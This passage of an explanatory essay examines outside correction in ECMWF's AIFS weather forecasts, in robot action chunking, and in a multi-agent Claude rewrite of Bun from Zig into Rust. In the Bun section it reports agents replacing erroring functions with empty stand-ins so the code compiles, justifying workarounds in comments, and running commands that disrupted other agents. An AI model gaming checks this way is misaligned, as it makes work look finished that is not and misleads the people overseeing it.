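3. Software repeatedly adjusts the starting conditions of the short forecast until it agrees closely with the observations, allowing for uncertainty in both.
4. The adjusted state becomes the new analysis, and the next long forecasts start from it.

The loop that runs for years is therefore the one between IFS and the observations. Each AIFS forecast starts from a state produced by that loop, but its output does not currently feed back into the loop, so an error in an AIFS forecast lasts only until that forecast ends. Years of good AIFS forecasts would be strong evidence about 15-day rollouts but no evidence about longer ones.

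Within that limit, the model does well. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that the errors of AIFS version 1 were typically 5 to 15% smaller than those of IFS in the medium range. AIFS rain forecasts were as good as IFS forecasts made half a day to a day later. AIFS located tropical cyclones much better than IFS but made them too weak, perhaps partly because its grid is coarser. The grid spacing is 31 km for AIFS and 9 km for IFS, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*.

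Fewer figures are available for version 2. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports errors in wave height around 10% smaller than those of the latest IFS. In parts of the stratosphere, version 2's forecasts stay useful three days longer than version 1's. Version 2 also correctly reproduces the large-scale rising and sinking of tropical air, which version 1 did not. This improvement did not directly raise its scores, so a model can score well while getting part of the physics wrong.

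Results at individual weather stations are less favorable to AIFS. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) counts the stations at which either IFS or AIFS was significantly better. Without adjustment, IFS was better at more stations in all three regions studied and at every range from 1 to 15 days. Statistical adjustment, which uses past observations to correct new forecasts, made the comparison closer. With one such method, IFS was better at 69% of the stations with a significant difference on day 1, but at 51% on day 10. In the tropics, adjusted AIFS forecasts were ahead at every range. This adjustment is also an outside correction, but it changes only the published forecast and never enters the rollout.

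### Forecasts with some observations withheld

In the experiment closest to an uncorrected comparison, ECMWF withheld one of four types of observation at a time: measurements taken within the atmosphere or at the surface (by weather stations, balloons and aircraft, for example), microwave readings from satellites, infrared readings from satellites, and measurements of how the atmosphere bends satellite navigation signals. IFS produced new analyses from the remaining observations for two three-month periods, and both models then made ten-day forecasts from those analyses.

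The largest losses for AIFS were equivalent to about six hours of forecast skill at day five. A five-day forecast made without any station, balloon or aircraft data was about as good in the Northern Hemisphere as a forecast for five days and six hours made with them. AIFS had a lead of about half a day over IFS there, so by this measure it still did better without these observations than IFS did with them. (The IFS in this experiment used a 27 km grid to save computing time, which may have flattered AIFS.)

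Observations matter more than these tests might suggest. Each test removed only one of the four types, and the other three, along with several smaller sources, continued to correct the analysis, so the result was a one-time loss of about six hours of skill. If all observations stopped, a new forecast could only continue the old one, and forecasts would lose another six hours of skill every six hours.

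AIFS generally lost more accuracy than IFS when observations were missing. For three of the four observation types, errors in its five-day forecasts of high-altitude tropical winds grew at least twice as much as those of IFS. One possible reason is that AIFS adds less error of its own, so errors in the starting state make up more of the total. Another is that the analyses no longer resembled those in its training data. For example, withholding the station, balloon and aircraft data lowered average air pressure in the analyses by up to 2 hPa at high latitudes. ECMWF could test the second explanation by training AIFS further on the altered analyses, but has not yet done so.

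Separate evidence shows that AIFS depends on the form of its corrections. In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded IFS, which made the analysis more accurate. But when Clare and colleagues started AIFS version 1 from the improved analyses, its errors in temperature two metres above the ground rose by up to 20%. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, explain that the upgrade had changed the treatment of sea ice and strengthened the link between ocean and atmosphere. Further training on the new analyses removed the problem except for a small effect in the Arctic, where there were few winter examples. As in the cylinder-flow experiments, more accurate inputs made predictions worse because they differed from the training inputs.

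The service therefore corrects AIFS on two timescales. New analyses replace its inputs four times a day, and developers occasionally train it on analyses collected during operation. Clare and colleagues found that adding more recent analyses to the training data improved its forecasts.

ECMWF is still developing a system that learns to forecast directly from observations, without the physics-based model in between. When researchers withheld some of those observations from a very early version, its forecasts deteriorated by up to a hundred times as much as those of IFS. Its developers suggest training it on examples with missing observations, but they have not yet shown that this works.

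### Robots that look more often

Under action chunking, a robot's policy gets no outside correction until it finishes a block of actions, yet robots often do better with longer blocks. The theory's explanation is that quick reactions can amplify errors. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* argues that another cause usually matters more: human demonstrators act partly from memory, and most policies have almost no memory.

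Suppose a person always pauses for ten steps to line up a part before inserting it. A policy given only the last two frames can't distinguish the start of the pause from its end. The best it can learn is to move on with probability 1/10 at each step, so it is still waiting after 20 steps in 12% of cases. A block of actions that covers the whole pause gets the length right. In practice, the study's policies sometimes did worse and repeated the same movement until time ran out.

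The researchers tested the idea on four simulated tasks. With human demonstrations, blocks of intermediate length worked best. With demonstrations from programs that acted only on information the policy also had, success was highest when the policy took a new observation after every action. When the researchers added hidden pauses and repeated movements to the program for attaching a leg to a table, longer blocks again worked best.

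This doesn't exclude compounding error, so the team tried to reduce it directly with a variant of DAgger on the table-leg task:

1. The policy attempts the task until it has failed 50 times.
2. A person watches each failure and marks the moment when the robot first went wrong.
3. The simulator returns to that moment, and a scripted expert finishes the task.
4. The team adds 40 of these corrections to the training data and trains the policy again.

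They did three rounds for each of five block lengths and two kinds of expert, so one person had to mark 1,500 failures. If long blocks worked mainly by limiting compounding error, the corrections should have helped short blocks most. The results shifted slightly towards shorter blocks when the expert had no hidden memory, but did not shift noticeably when the expert had hidden memory.

The corrections fixed ordinary mistakes, such as missing the hole, but the robot still got stuck repeating its alignment movements. The expert's corrections contained the same unexplained pauses as the demonstrations, so the policy could not learn from them when to stop. As in the prize-and-frog example, the learner lacked information that the expert had.

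This is good evidence that compounding error was a secondary problem in this task, but not that it is secondary in general. With only 100 demonstrations instead of 200 or more, even the policy trained on a memoryless expert did best with blocks of four actions, presumably because it had seen too few states. The corrections also came from a script, whereas a person taking over from a stuck robot might insert the part, which would teach the policy more than another pause.

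If missing memory is the problem, policies that receive more past frames should be able to take new observations more often. The team tested this on real two-armed robots, which had to shake a single pill out of a bottle or slide a slip of paper into a small bag. Each figure comes from 20 attempts.

| Frames the policy sees | Actions per block | Success, pill | Success, paper slip |
|---|---|---|---|
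| 2 | 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 8 | 75% | 80% |
| 8 | 2 | 90% | 85% |
| 8 | 8 | 60% | 55% |

At ten actions per second, a block of two lasts 0.2 seconds and a block of eight lasts 0.8. More frequent correction helped the policy with eight frames but hurt the one with two. The best combination beat the usual one (two frames and eight actions) by only three successes in 20 for the pill and one for the slip, which could easily be chance. The opposite effects of more frequent correction on the two policies are more convincing because they appeared in both tasks and resemble the simulated results. With 12 frames and blocks of two, however, success fell to 75% in both tasks. The study's explanation is that longer histories require more training data.

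### A program rewritten under test

Software agents can easily get outside corrections, because a compiler or a test can check their work without a person. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes in detail a project that relied on such checks. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. It was written in 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory by hand, and it had crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these problems.

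Over 11 days in May 2026, up to about 64 copies of Claude at a time translated the whole program into Rust. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, at least two others looked for mistakes and another applied their suggestions. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning. They caught real bugs, including code that compiled but would have released the same piece of memory twice. Their comments were not outside corrections, however, since they came from the same model. The outside information came mostly from other programs:

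| Stage | What entered the loop |
|---|---|
| Translation | The original Zig code |
| Compiling | About 16,000 compiler errors, grouped by file |
| First runs | A crash report for each command that failed |
| Tests on one machine | Error messages from failing tests, about 100 test files at a time |
| Tests on six platforms | Failing tests from each platform, until none remained |

The compiler ran only at the start of each round. Its errors went into a file, and the agents worked through them before the compiler ran again. The tests worked in much the same way. In the first two days of testing on all platforms, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

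The first draft gives a rough idea of the result without correction, and according to Sumner none of it worked. This understates what the model could do alone, because the agents were told not to run the compiler while translating. But even a very careful translation would probably have needed correction. If each of the 1,448 files had, say, a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, the chance that all of them were right would be about one in two million. On average, around 14 files would be wrong, and checks that caught 95% of those would leave fewer than one.

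This arithmetic assumes that the agents respond to a failed check by fixing the mistake. At one point, after being told to get everything to compile, they instead replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner noticed and told the reviewers to reject any code that needed such a comment, and the behavior stopped within hours. Earlier, about two minutes into the full translation, some agents had run commands that disrupted the others' work, and Sumner had to forbid those too. Sumner was therefore also a source of outside correction, watching the output for most of the 11 days and changing the instructions when something went wrong.

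The tests were unusually thorough, making almost 1.4 million separate checks on Linux. They were written in TypeScript, so they applied equally to the old and new versions. Sumner merged the new version only after every test passed, and reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Rust as in the old language but behaves differently. In one case, Rust dropped a necessary step from the build for users but kept it in the build for developers, where everything worked. In another, a temporary value left in the code cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit.

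Such faults show up only when someone checks something new. After the merge, the team ran Bun's parsers (the parts that read code and data files) on 100 billion automatically generated inputs, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. Everyday use also tests the Rust version, which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used since June. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside an installed copy of Claude Code. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change, apart from a faster start.

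Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025. The project began as a week-long trial that Sumner did not expect to succeed, and a failed trial might never have become public. This one published success shows that such a project is possible, but we can't infer from it how often such projects work. Nobody repeated the rewrite without the reviewers, the tests or the engineer, so we also can't say how much each contributed.

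The task also suited this method. The old program defined the right behavior, the agents could return to its code at any time, and the tests already existed. Models in the document-editing experiments had no such checks, and even the best ones damaged the documents. For a new program, someone first has to decide what it should do and write the tests. If the same model writes both the tests and the code, the same misunderstanding can end up in both.
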